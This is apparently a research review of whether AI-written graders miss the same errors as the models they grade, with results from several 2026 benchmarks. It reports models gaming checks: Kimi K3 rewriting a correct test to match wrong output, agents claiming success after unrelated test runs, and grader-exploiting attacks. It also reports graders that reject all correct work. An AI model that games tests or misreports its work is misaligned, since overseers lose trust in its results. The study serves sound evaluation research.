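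To find out, one could have families A and B each write graders for the same tasks and each submit work that an independent check has shown to be wrong. Suppose the graded model in the example belongs to family A, and family B takes shortcuts only on the second kind of task. The graders would then accept these shares of the wrong work:

| | A's wrong work | B's wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| A's graders | 30% | 10% |
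| B's graders | 10% | 30% |

The shared-author effect is the interaction of the four rates. Write AB for the rate at which A's graders accept B's wrong work, and so on:

interaction = (AA − BA) − (AB − BB) = AA + BB − AB − BA

Here it is 30 + 30 − 10 − 10 = 40 percentage points. Suppose each rate is the sum of the grader's general leniency, the general difficulty of catching faults from the family that produced the work and, where grader and work come from the same family, an extra amount. The leniency of A's graders is added in AA and subtracted in AB, so it cancels, as do the other general terms. Only the two extra amounts remain, and they average 20 points per family. The four rates aren't enough to determine how the total divides between A and B, though adding a third family would help to separate them.

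A lenient grader does not produce an interaction by itself. Suppose A's graders accept 40% of wrong work and B's accept 10%, whichever model did the work. The interaction is then zero, though someone who looked only at A's graders on A's work would see a worrying 40%.

A model that takes more shortcuts will get more of them past almost any grader, so a high number of missed shortcuts doesn't show that the grader and the model share errors. The rates therefore have to be shares of wrong submissions, not of all attempts. Suppose model family A takes shortcuts in 40% of attempts and family B in 10%, while A's graders miss 40% of all shortcuts and B's miss 10%. As shares of all attempts, the four rates are 16%, 4%, 4% and 1%, which gives an interaction of 16 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 9 points, even though each grader misses the same share of both families' shortcuts. If the rates are shares of wrong submissions,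 the interaction is zero.

The interaction can also be misleading if leniency and difficulty multiply instead of adding. Rates of 40% for AA, 20% for AB and BA, and 10% for BB give an interaction of ten points, even though each grader is twice as likely to accept A's wrong work as B's. It would be sensible to also report the ratio (AA × BB) / (AB × BA), which is 1 here, meaning no effect.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) comes close to this design and illustrates what an incomplete version can't settle. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services (for documents and payments, room booking and equipment loans) along with its own tests. Then either a fresh copy of the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote further tests. On 46 planted faults, the Claude tests caught 95.4% on average and the GPT tests 85.1%. The Claude tests did better on thirteen faults, the GPT tests did better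 on none, and the rest were ties.

Claude may simply have been better at writing tests, which would explain why the result looks like the opposite of a shared-author effect. Sion and April acknowledge that the comparison confounds the provider with the model's capability. GPT-5.5 wrote no services for the two models to test, so half of the four-cell design is missing. More seriously, all of Claude's own programs were correct, and the faults came from Sion and April themselves and from Mistral and Qwen models. The study therefore compares two values of E[*m*] and does not test whether either model misses the mistakes it tends to make.

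### How the errors could come to coincide

The formula doesn't explain why the covariance would be positive. There are at least three possible reasons, and I can illustrate each with the contacts task, in which a script must leave one row per email address regardless of letter case.

One shared error is a misreading of the task. Sion and April describe how a model can misinterpret a specification and write both a program and its tests from that misinterpretation, so the tests pass even though the program is wrong. For instance, a model might take "duplicate" to mean an identical row. Its script would then leave both `ana@example.com` and `ANA@example.com` in the file, and its grader would check only that no row occurs twice. Having a different author write the tests helps if the misreading was a one-off. It may not help if both authors are instances of the same model, since they share training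 data and whatever biases came with it. Tests that models write for their own code do often repeat the code's mistakes, but this alone doesn't show whether the mistakes come from the model's biases or from what it has just read.

A model can also interpret the task correctly but apply the same low standard of completion to its work and its grader. If it treats a job as finished once the script runs without an error and writes a file, it may stop there when it does the work and require no more when it writes the grader. That would produce the weak graders that check only the exit code or the columns. Qwen3-Coder's vacuous tests in TensorBench are consistent with such a standard.

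The remaining way for the grader and the graded model to share an error is for both to overlook a case that needs checking. For example, a script that splits every line at the commas will garble a contact called "Smith, Ana", but a grader won't catch the error if its hidden file contains no name with a comma. This can happen even if neither model has misread the task or lowered a standard.

Sion and April saw something like this in the tests that Claude wrote for its own services. Claude correctly tied a payment's idempotency key, a label that keeps a repeated request from going through twice, to the user rather than the login session, but it never tested this. Two of the planted faults were of this kind, one involving the key and the other the markers for moving between pages of results. Claude's tests missed them in all ten trials, while the fresh copy of the same model caught them in six.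 The fresh copy also got altered versions of the program to try its tests on, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Still, it suggests that some ignorance is specific to a single session rather than shared across the model or its family.

Gaps in knowledge should be more stable. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that when one model writes code and a related model reviews it, the chance that both miss an error approaches the chance that a single model misses it, rather than the much smaller product of the two chances. Zietsman tested models as reviewers of short functions, each with one planted bug and no specification to check it against. Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. Bugs that broke a specialist convention were harder. Four models each had five attempts to find a violation of a medical coding rule, and all 20 failed.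 Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q, an assistant built on a Claude model, never did, and Claude even declared the swapped values correct.

The medical rule would add nothing to the interaction, because ignorance that every family shares makes every grader more lenient towards everyone. The fuel rule fits a shared-author effect better, since some models know it and others don't. But knowledge of these rules doesn't divide very neatly by family. Codex shared Claude's gap, while Amazon Q always missed an error in the check digit of a ship's identification number that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always caught. The samples are also very small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis. Like Sion and April, Zietsman measured only how often models miss errors, not how often they make those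 errors themselves. For gaps in knowledge, the first is fairly good evidence of the second, because a model that believes the swapped values are correct would presumably write them into its own code.

Knight and Leveson's point about which faults survive testing makes all three routes more plausible. A model that tests its work before submitting it will remove the mistakes it can recognise, leaving only those it can't. A grader written by a related model may not recognise them either.

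### Why the covariance could be negative

A good reply to this argument is that a model that has learned a shortcut may guard against it. A model that often special-cases the visible example has presumably learned, at least roughly, that a visible example makes a weak test, so it might choose hidden inputs when it writes a grader. In the numerical example, this would swap the two graders' rows, so the same-family grader would let through 1% and the other family's grader 3%.

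Negative covariance occurs in practice. In an experiment on railway signalling that Littlewood, Popov and colleagues analysed, 27 students looked for planted faults by reading code and 36 by running tests. In one of the two programs, the readers tended to miss what the testers caught. One reader and one tester together would have missed 17.9% of its faults, compared with 21.7% if their misses had been independent. In the other program the figures were almost the same, at 19.9% and 19.4%. However, the experiment compared two ways of finding faults, so it doesn't show that people who make a certain mistake are good at finding it.

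A grader also does a different job from the program it grades. The sound grader for the contacts task compares sets of addresses and never removes a duplicate. Popov and Strigini say that engineers often trust checkers for this reason, but think the belief deserves more scrutiny. Similar intuitions about independently written programs proved wrong. Doing a different job also helps little against a misreading, because both the script and the grader depend on what "duplicate" means.

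The sign of the covariance may therefore depend on why the work is wrong. A model can only guard against a shortcut that it recognises as one. It can recognise deliberate special-casing, but if it has misread the task, or has never thought about commas in names, it doesn't know there is an error to guard against. A low standard of completion lies in between, since a model may know that an exit code proves little and still think it good enough. If honest mistakes push the covariance up and deliberate shortcuts push it down, an experiment that pools all wrong work could show no interaction even though both effects are real. The experiment would need to measure the four acceptance rates separately for each kind of fault.

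## Benchmarks that score graders written by models

Every grader misses some wrong work, so anyone looking for a shared-author effect first needs to know how often model-written graders go wrong in general. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure this by running model-written graders on submissions known to be right or wrong. They provide the best controlled evidence on whether such graders are lenient, and most of it suggests that the graders are too strict.

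### Errors in both directions

VerifierBench, from Yin and colleagues, has 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks. In 95 of them an agent must call the right functions with the right arguments. In 80 it must leave a simulated environment, such as a shop or a bank, in the right state, and in 47 it must repair real code. A model that writes a grader gets the same instruction and environment as a model that solves the task, but no reference solution. Yin and colleagues then run the finished grader on hidden cases, whose labels they had audited beforehand. There are 4,993 cases in four groups:

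| Group | Cases | Right verdict | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass | One known solution per task |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | Pass | The same solution in another form (840), or another way of doing the task (504) |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Fail | Unfinished, partial or subtly wrong work, or work that breaks something else |
| Attacks | 798 | Fail | Work that exploits a missing check, fakes a sign of success or interferes with the grader |

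The attacks are the closest equivalent to shortcuts. The main score is the normalised balanced accuracy:

score = % of correct work accepted + % of wrong work rejected − 100

Both percentages are averages over tasks. A perfect grader scores 100. A grader that passes everything scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and so does one that fails everything. A grader gets no credit for a case on which it crashes or runs out of time. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, recommends reporting both rates together, because a grader can catch many faults by rejecting a lot of work, including permitted work.

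The table shows eight of the 19 models, all of which ran in the same agent software, a program called Pi.

| Author of the graders | Correct work accepted | Wrong work rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
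| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 57.6% | 82.6% | 13.6% | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 13.2% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

All 19 models' graders were better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work, and they accepted 0.8% to 13.6% of attacks. Graders sometimes failed to accept correct work because they crashed or timed out, but every model's graders more often returned an explicit "fail".

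These averages hide large differences between kinds of task. The average model's graders accepted 79.2% of correct work on function-call tasks, 40.2% on code repairs and 27.7% on tasks about the state of an environment. Graders accepted attacks mostly on the kinds of task where they also accepted more correct work. On function calls, graders written by Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 accepted 31% of attacks, while on code repairs the graders from 17 of the 19 models accepted none. Accepting more correct work doesn't always mean accepting more attacks, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's graders accepted 86.5% of correct function calls and only 1.8% of attacks on those tasks.

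If every case counts equally, graders written by every model except GPT-5.6 Sol also accepted attacks more often than ordinary errors. GPT-6 Astra's graders accepted 10.5% of attacks and 5.5% of ordinary errors, and Opus 4.8's accepted 19.8% of attacks and 14.8% of ordinary errors. A grader's overall rate of false acceptance may therefore understate how often it accepts shortcuts.

### Graders that reject everything

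In the records of nine models, graders that reject every submission for their task account for 88% to 96% of all false rejections. Yin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write graders for the whole benchmark four more times, with two kinds of agent software and two levels of reasoning effort. Each time, between 68 and 75 of the 222 graders rejected every submission.

A grader that rejects everything accepts no attacks, so it lowers the average rate of accepted attacks even though it can't recognise one. In one of the four runs, 75 of the 222 graders rejected everything, and the average rate of accepted attacks was 7.3%. Leaving out those 75 would raise the rate to 7.3% × 222/147, or about 11%. In the run with the highest rate, the same calculation would raise it from 9.7% to about 14%.

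The higher figure is more relevant to training. The pipelines behind SWE-Universe and DeepSeek-V3.2 discard a grader if no solution passes it, so a grader that rejects everything would never reach the model in training. The remaining graders are more lenient, on average, than the full set that models write.

However, the calculation doesn't show that including strict graders in the average hides many accepted attacks on every kind of task. In the main results, GPT-6 Astra's graders accepted 17.1% of attacks on function calls, 0.2% on state tasks and none on code repairs. The graders that reject everything are probably most common on state tasks, where the acceptance of correct work is lowest. If so, leaving them out would raise the average mainly by giving function calls more weight. Even the graders for state tasks that accept correct work must accept fewer than 1% of attacks.

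In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured model-written graders directly on simpler tasks. They had models write a test suite for a short Python function from its description alone, in one go and without reasoning first. They then ran the suites on solutions that a much more thorough set of tests had already sorted into correct and wrong. The suites accepted only 4% to 44% of the correct solutions and rejected at least 94% of the wrong ones. For 164 functions, the table compares all suites with the minority that accepted the reference solution.

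| Author of the suites | Suites that accept the reference | Wrong solutions accepted by all suites | Wrong solutions accepted by that minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21% | 4% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 2% | 14% |

The usable suites accept wrong code at least twice as often as the full set does, so the full set seems better at catching wrong code partly because some of its suites reject correct code too. Of the suites written by Mistral 7B, a weaker model, only eight accepted the reference solution, and two of those accepted every solution.

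The models often judged solutions more accurately than their test suites did. Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.90 when it judged individual solutions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while its test suites scored 0.59 on the same solutions. The usual fault in the suites was a wrong expected value. In one set of 164 suites from the 14B model, 115 ran properly but rejected the reference solution because the model had miscalculated an output or invented a requirement. When Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong values with the reference solution's own outputs, 69% of the suites accepted the reference, up from 21%. Those suites still caught about 95% of wrong solutions, so removing the excessive strictness did not uncover much leniency in this model's tests.

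The 4% to 44% range was measured without reasoning, which the strongest models can use. In a smaller trial on 80 functions, Opus 4.8 accepted 49% of correct solutions without reasoning and 79% with it. GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 32%, a change within the margin of error.

### Self-tests that share the grader's assumptions

An agent that can run code could catch such errors by testing its grader on one solution that should pass and one that should fail. Yin and colleagues investigated why this often doesn't work by examining 16 faulty graders that GPT-6 Astra had written for 12 tasks. For eight of the graders, the agent submitted its work without ever having seen a complete correct solution pass. For the other eight, it had tested only solutions that the faulty check already allowed. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing.

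One task was to repair a fault in how Django, a Python web framework, builds certain database queries. The grader rejected any repair that edited a file named `__init__.py`. The task did not forbid such edits, and all four of the correct hidden repairs changed an ordinary source file with that name. The agent had tested its grader on a repair to a different file, `query.py`, and fixed several technical problems until that repair passed and the wrong ones failed. These tests never triggered the ban on `__init__.py`, and more trial repairs to `query.py` would not have triggered it either. In different agent software, the same model wrote a grader without the ban. That grader accepted all four correct repairs and rejected all ten wrong ones.

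Another grader, written by Qwen3.7 Plus, was both too strict and too lenient. The task required six analyses of DNA sequences. The grader rejected some correct submissions because they left out an optional setting whose default value was already correct. It also accepted a submission with an extra call, which the benchmark counts as wrong. None of the agent's trial solutions left out the setting or had an extra call, though the incomplete one had calls missing.

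Yin and colleagues chose these examples to explain known failures, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that having a model test its own grader is a poor way to catch shortcuts it overlooked when writing the grader. The model also writes the trial solutions, so if it doesn't think of a shortcut, it is unlikely to test for it.

### The influence of agent software and instructions

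The graders a model writes can be good or nearly useless depending on the software the model runs in. In their work on Veritas, a system for generating graders, Zhang and colleagues had the same model, GLM-5.2, write graders in Veritas and in seven ordinary agent programs. They used Cohen's kappa, as in the TensorBench audit, to measure how well these graders' verdicts agreed with those of the benchmarks' official graders, and counted a missing verdict as an error.

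| Benchmark | Worst ordinary program | Best ordinary program | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.16 (Gemini CLI) | 0.73 (Claude Code) | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.40 (Gemini CLI) | 0.69 (Pi) | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench | −0.04 (Terminus 2) | 0.39 (Codex CLI) | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | −0.20 (Pi) | 0.47 (OpenCode) | 0.55 |

Some of this happens because programs fail to produce a working grader. On Terminal-Bench, Pi's graders gave no verdict on 67 of 189 submissions, but the verdicts they did give agreed with the official ones better than any other program's did.

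VerifierBench scores also depend on the agent software. Moving Opus 4.8 from Pi to Claude Code raised its score from 54.0 to 66.2 and reduced accepted attacks from 13.5% to 7.8%, while moving GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex lowered its score from 52.9 to 26.2. Differences in agent software complicated the TensorBench comparison too, and these gaps show how large their effect can be. More reasoning effort made little difference overall, but it could make graders more lenient. On function calls in Pi, GPT-6 Astra's graders accepted 63 more correct submissions at high effort than at low, but they also accepted 128 wrong ones that they had rejected at low effort.

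Veritas adds three things to the ordinary program OpenCode: a notice listing the evidence that the grader will see, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and air travel, and nine short principles for writing a grader. One principle is to use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong.

Zhang and colleagues removed the additions one at a time. On τ²-bench, agreement fell from 0.79 to 0.73 without the notice, to 0.47 without the library and to 0.25 without the principles, far below the 0.56 that OpenCode achieved with no additions. With extra information but no principles, the agent wrote more checks, and these rejected more correct work. Most configurations ran only once, and two runs of the same one differed by as much as 0.08, so the 0.06 drop without the notice could be chance. The drop without the principles is much too large to be chance, at least on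 this benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the principles lowered agreement by only 0.03.

On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's instruction to compare as weakly as possible did not visibly make its graders more lenient toward damaged solutions. Graders from Veritas and plain OpenCode both rejected 89% of those solutions, and Veritas's accepted 45% of reference solutions, compared with 36% for OpenCode's.

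Accepting 45% of reference solutions is still poor, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated graders mainly reject correct work, while official graders more often accept wrong work. The contrast is plausible, but the two kinds of grader were not tested on the same submissions. When an official grader accepted a wrong submission, Zhang and colleagues reasonably removed it from the set used to score the generated graders, since its official verdict was false. The generated graders were therefore not tested on some of the wrong work that was hardest to catch. A fair comparison would run both kinds of grader on those submissions too.

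### Graders that check too little

Some generated graders accepted plainly wrong work. One task in Terminal-Bench-Science asks for a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment comes with a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. Plain OpenCode's grader ran the submitted program on recordings of an undamaged plate and checked only that it returned a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Veritas's grader simulated damage at three known points and required an answer within 3 cm of each, which the placeholder could not give. OpenCode's grader has the same flaw as the contacts grader that checks for the right columns but not the right values.

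In a banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity and log the verification in the database. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and deleted the logging step. Plain OpenCode's grader still accepted the run, because the conversation contained a request for identity details and the customer's date of birth. Veritas's grader rejected the run because it required the database record. GLM-5.2 wrote both graders in each of these examples, so the model could write the better check.

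Veritas can be lenient too, in ways its evaluation would not detect. One Terminal-Bench task is to find the positions in six protein sequences that have an unnamed feature. The agents writing the graders did not have the answer. When Qwen3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote graders as ordinary programs, each guessed the answer, required an exact match and so rejected the correct solution. Their Veritas graders checked only the format and whether each chosen position held cysteine, the amino acid that the feature always involves. These graders gave the right verdict on all seven test submissions, but they would have passed a complete answer that chose the wrong cysteines. None of the six wrong submissions tested this, since each had a missing or damaged answer file.

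Leniency in a grader is easier to see when its author has working code to test against. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) sets 90 tasks in which an agent adds tests to a real software project. The tests must pass on the project's code and fail when the functions they cover are hollowed out, for example by making each function always return the same value. A judge model also checks that the tests cover everything the task asked for. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex, met all the requirements 44% of the time. Models failed the coverage check more often than the hollowed-out code check, so not every failure is a case of leniency. When tests passed on hollowed-out code, the usual reason was weak assertions.

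For example, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail, and the hollowed-out version of the function only returned 0. GPT-5.4 chose a case in which all the messages had already been read, then asserted that the function returned 0, made no changes and left two messages in the mailbox. The hollowed-out version would pass these checks too. The reference tests used cases in which messages should be deleted, moved or marked as read.

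*QTestBench* (2026), which covers tests for quantum programs, also differs from the general pattern. Across its two sets of tasks, models were better at accepting correct code than at rejecting wrong code. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 out of 1 for accepting correct programs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88 and GPT-5.4 0.83. Opus 4.6 had the best score for detecting bugs, about 0.8. Of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder were still very strict, with acceptance scores of 0.42 and 0.37. Qwen3-Coder had written more vacuous tests than any other model in TensorBench, so the same model can be too lenient in one setting and too strict in another.

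Whether a model's graders err toward leniency or strictness may depend on whether it can test them on a working solution. In SWE Atlas, an agent can run its tests on working code and remove any assertion that fails, so the errors that remain are mostly assertions that are too weak. Models in VerifierBench have no working solution and tend to write graders that are too strict. If this explanation is right, a training pipeline that requires graders to pass a known solution will tend to replace strict graders with lenient ones. The sham graders in SWE-Universe, which searched for words from the developer's repair, fit this explanation. No benchmark has yet tested it by giving the same models a working solution for some tasks and withholding it for others.

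### Where the wrong submissions came from

A study can detect a shared-author effect only if it includes wrong work from the grader's own model family, and these benchmarks contain little of it. Yin and colleagues constructed their wrong submissions and gave every model's graders the same ones. GPT-6 Astra's graders accepted 7.4% of the attacks, but that rate doesn't show whether they would miss more shortcuts from an OpenAI model than from a Claude model. Zhang and colleagues relied mostly on empty runs and damaged versions of correct solutions, and Raghavendra and colleagues on hollowed-out functions.

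Constructed errors may also be a poor guide to how often graders miss real ones. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) used faults that five models had made in their own code. Its test suites caught at most about 30% of them, even with inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour. In VerifierBench, graders rejected 79% to 96% of wrong work. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the suites followed traditional testing criteria, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution. In *QTestBench*, however, each model's results were very similar for bugs planted by researchers and for naturally occurring wrong solutions.

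*Judging Is Not Enumerating* is a partial exception. Its wrong solutions came from Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and some of the test suites were also written by Qwen models. Among suites that accepted the reference solution, Qwen's accepted 8% to 17% of these wrong solutions and Llama's accepted 14% to 23%. This is the opposite of what a shared-author effect would produce, though the Llama models may simply write worse tests. The paper has no wrong solutions from Llama, so it can't show how the two sets of suites would compare on those.

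Chen and colleagues also tested whether suites accept correct solutions more readily when they come from the same model family, using a second set of correct solutions from three families other than Qwen. Among the suites by Qwen2.5 14B that had accepted the reference, the share of correct solutions rejected was 6.4%, up from 1.0% with the Qwen solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the familiar style of the Qwen solutions had helped these suites accept them. But suites by other families also rejected more of the new solutions. After wrong expected values were repaired, the rate rose from 3.5% to 12.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.9% to 16.1% for Mistral 7B, compared with 3.6% to 7.5% for Qwen2.5 14B. The new solutions were evidently harder for every grader to accept, so familiarity with Qwen's style can't be the main explanation.

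## Experiments in which one model writes both the code and its tests

The benchmarks of model-written graders contain little incorrect work by the model that wrote the grader. Experiments in which one model writes both a program and the tests that decide whether it is finished fill this gap, because the tests are run on their author's own mistakes. If the model that writes a grader and the model being graded ever share a standard for what counts as "done", they should share it here, where they are the same model. But most of these experiments never run the same tests on mistakes by another model family, so they can't show whether the tests are lenient toward their author's mistakes in particular or lenient in general.

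### Wrong work that follows a passing test run

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains of 20 requests each. Each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one. The agent starts every request in a fresh conversation. Hidden tests check its work, but it never learns the results. Ten agents completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests, but on average only 51% of the chains ended with every hidden test passing.

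The agents ran tests before 97% of 55,487 submissions, but a passing run was only a weak sign that the work was right. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, and they made up 59% of the wrong submissions. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run.

Cuadron and Gupta explain this by saying that agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked". Their closer look at 600 submissions, from earlier runs with five models, suggests that much of the problem is instead that agents accept passing old tests as evidence that a new feature works, which is different from writing tests that repeat the code's mistake. The agents had written a test file in only 22% of the wrong submissions and 10% of the correct ones. In half of the wrong submissions where the last run passed and the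 agent announced success, that run was the project's existing test suite, which did not include the hidden tests for the new request. In at least 43 of the 300 wrong submissions, the agent's output had named a test that later failed in the hidden check, and the agent submitted anyway.

Asking a model to review finished code did not help much either. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run tests before deciding. They were right 53% of the time on average. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. In only 2% to 13% of pairs, the correct version passed the models' own tests and the wrong version failed them.

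Each GPT reviewer accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong code and 37% to 52% of other authors' wrong code. Each also accepted far more of its own *correct* code than of other authors', by a similar margin, so the reviewers seem to have been more willing to accept familiar work in general, rather than blind to particular errors. Each was strict with every other author and showed no visible leniency toward the other two GPT models. Reviewing code also differs from writing a grading program, which has to specify particular inputs and expected results.

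### Tests written from the specification alone

An appendix to BOBA-Bench addresses graders more directly. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specification of a request, without seeing any implementation. Each model wrote eight suites for one request per project, and the researchers ran them on the correct human code and on wrong implementations of the same request. They could measure how often a model's suites rejected wrong code only in projects where that model had itself produced a wrong implementation, so each model's suites ran against its own mistakes.

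| Author of suites and wrong code | Suites that pass the correct human code | Wrong implementations that the suites fail | 95% interval for wrong code | Projects with wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 1.0–28.9% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 23.3–78.3% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 42.5–92.7% | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 67.0–97.5% | 20 |

These figures cover only 7 to 20 projects per model, too few to rank the models. For example, the intervals for GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 overlap for more than half their length. A suite can also fail wrong code for the wrong reason. GLM-5.2's suites caught most of the model's mistakes, but more than half of those suites also failed correct code.

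Fable 5's test suites did not pass correct human code 44% of the time, but they failed Fable's own wrong code only 13% of the time. About 11% of the suites did not run at all, which may account for part of the 44%, and the two figures come from different sets of projects. If the gap is real, Fable's tests fitted its own reading of the request better than the developers' reading, as one would expect if the same misunderstanding went into both its code and its tests.

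Another possible explanation is that Fable 5's mistakes were subtle ones that any test would miss, since it had wrong implementations in the fewest projects. Nobody checked this by running GLM's suites on Fable's mistakes. Fable models may also be better at writing code than at writing tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), a study of engineering software, found that the newer Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87.1% of trials, more often than any of 14 other models. But only 49.9% of its tests accepted correct code and rejected known faulty versions, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

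### Tests written after faulty code

People usually ask a model for tests after it has written the program, in the same conversation. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how this order affects the tests. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, write ten solutions for each task in three collections of Python problems. They discarded solutions that were correct, crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests. From the rest, they kept one solution per task for each model, the one that failed the fewest reference tests and so had the least obvious fault.

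Each model then wrote tests under several conditions, including one where it saw only the task description, in a fresh session, and one where it saw the description and the faulty code. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution. Adding the code to the description lowered detection for every model, by 9.1 points for Haiku 4.5, 18.2 points for GPT-4.1-mini, and an average of 13.2 points across the five. Tests based on both the description and the code did only 1.9 points better than tests based on the code alone.

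To imitate an ordinary coding session, the researchers also put the faulty solution into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, then asked the model to write tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description in a fresh session detected about 25%. Asking the model to summarise the code, reason step by step or check its tests afterwards did not close the gap.

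Tests written by a model that has seen the code often reach the fault but expect the wrong answer. The data don't support the idea that such a model writes fewer or narrower tests. Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had to check its own suite, but detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone. Almost all the suites ran more than 90% of the lines of code. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty code and the reference solution give different answers, whatever answer the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often did worse on this measure.

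In the contacts task, this would look like a test file that does contain a good input, a contact called "Smith, Ana". The script splits the line at the wrong comma, and the test's author, who has just read the script, uses the garbled row as the expected value.

Konstantinou and colleagues provide strong evidence that models write worse tests when they see faulty code. Their evidence on whether authorship matters is weaker, because they did not show any model another model's faulty code. Test quality fell about as much when the code came in a fresh request as when it appeared to be the model's own reply, which suggests that the harm comes from seeing the code. A GPT model that reads a Claude model's faulty script might copy the fault into its tests just as readily.

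The remaining misses matter more for graders. Tests written from the description alone still missed about 75% of the faults. Some of these misses are actually false rejections, because a test that fails both the faulty code and the reference solution counts as a miss. Selecting hard faults also raises the figure. But copying can't explain any of these misses, because the fresh session had no code to copy from.

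### Reference values that repeat an error

Hamdi and colleagues studied finite element analysis, which computes how a structure bends or stretches by dividing it into many small pieces. A reader can often check the answer to an ordinary Python problem by eye, but not the output of a finite element program, because a wrong program can produce plausible numbers. To test such a program, an agent usually has to calculate the expected result itself, and it can make the same mistake there that it made in the program.

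Six models worked on 17 of these tasks in two kinds of agent software that let them run and revise their code. Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 finished submissions that failed an independent check. Three judge models sorted the failures in the agents' own testing into categories, and GPT-6 Astra decided the 145 cases on which they disagreed. One submission could fall into several categories:

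| Weakness in the agent's own testing | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests leave out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 | 73.1% |
| Tests check only general properties | 175 | 70.3% |
| Code and reference calculation share an unvalidated assumption or error | 71 | 28.5% |
| Agent changes the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% |
| Agent changes the code after testing it | 15 | 6.0% |
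| Assertions are too loose to catch a real error | 11 | 4.4% |

In one task, Kimi K3 had to compute the stress in a metal bar that hardens as it deforms permanently. It misinterpreted one of the material parameters and used the same interpretation in both the program and the expected results of its tests. The tests passed, but the submission failed four of the five independent checks. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because their expected results would have relied on the same misinterpretation.

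In a related task, Kimi K3 first wrote a test with the correct expected stress, and the test failed because the program's output was wrong. Kimi then replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the wrong output and submitted the program unchanged. This is a different kind of leniency, since the agent had a sound test and discarded it.

Most of the failures were less subtle. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver for vibrating structures only on a cube lined up with the axes, and the solver failed on a distorted shape. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test that allowed an error larger than the movement being measured, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

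These percentages describe failed submissions only. Successful agents may have tested just as little and succeeded through luck or better engineering, so the study can't show how much harm thin testing does. The 28.5% also depends on judge models' ratings of whether an assumption was "shared". Still, the study suggests that testing too little is much more common than testing with the wrong expected answer, at least in this field.

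### When an agent considers the job finished

A model may understand the task and still stop too soon. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, a working data table written with React, a toolkit for web pages. The agents had to rebuild it as a reusable library for Angular, a different toolkit. They could run the original to check any behaviour they were unsure about. A hidden suite of 222 tests checked the finished table by operating it in a browser.

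In six runs the agents had no access to this suite. They wrote unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, and stopped when they were satisfied. Their libraries passed 148 to 189 of the 222 browser tests. The libraries were real implementations but unfinished, and the unit tests did not check for the missing interactive behaviour. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

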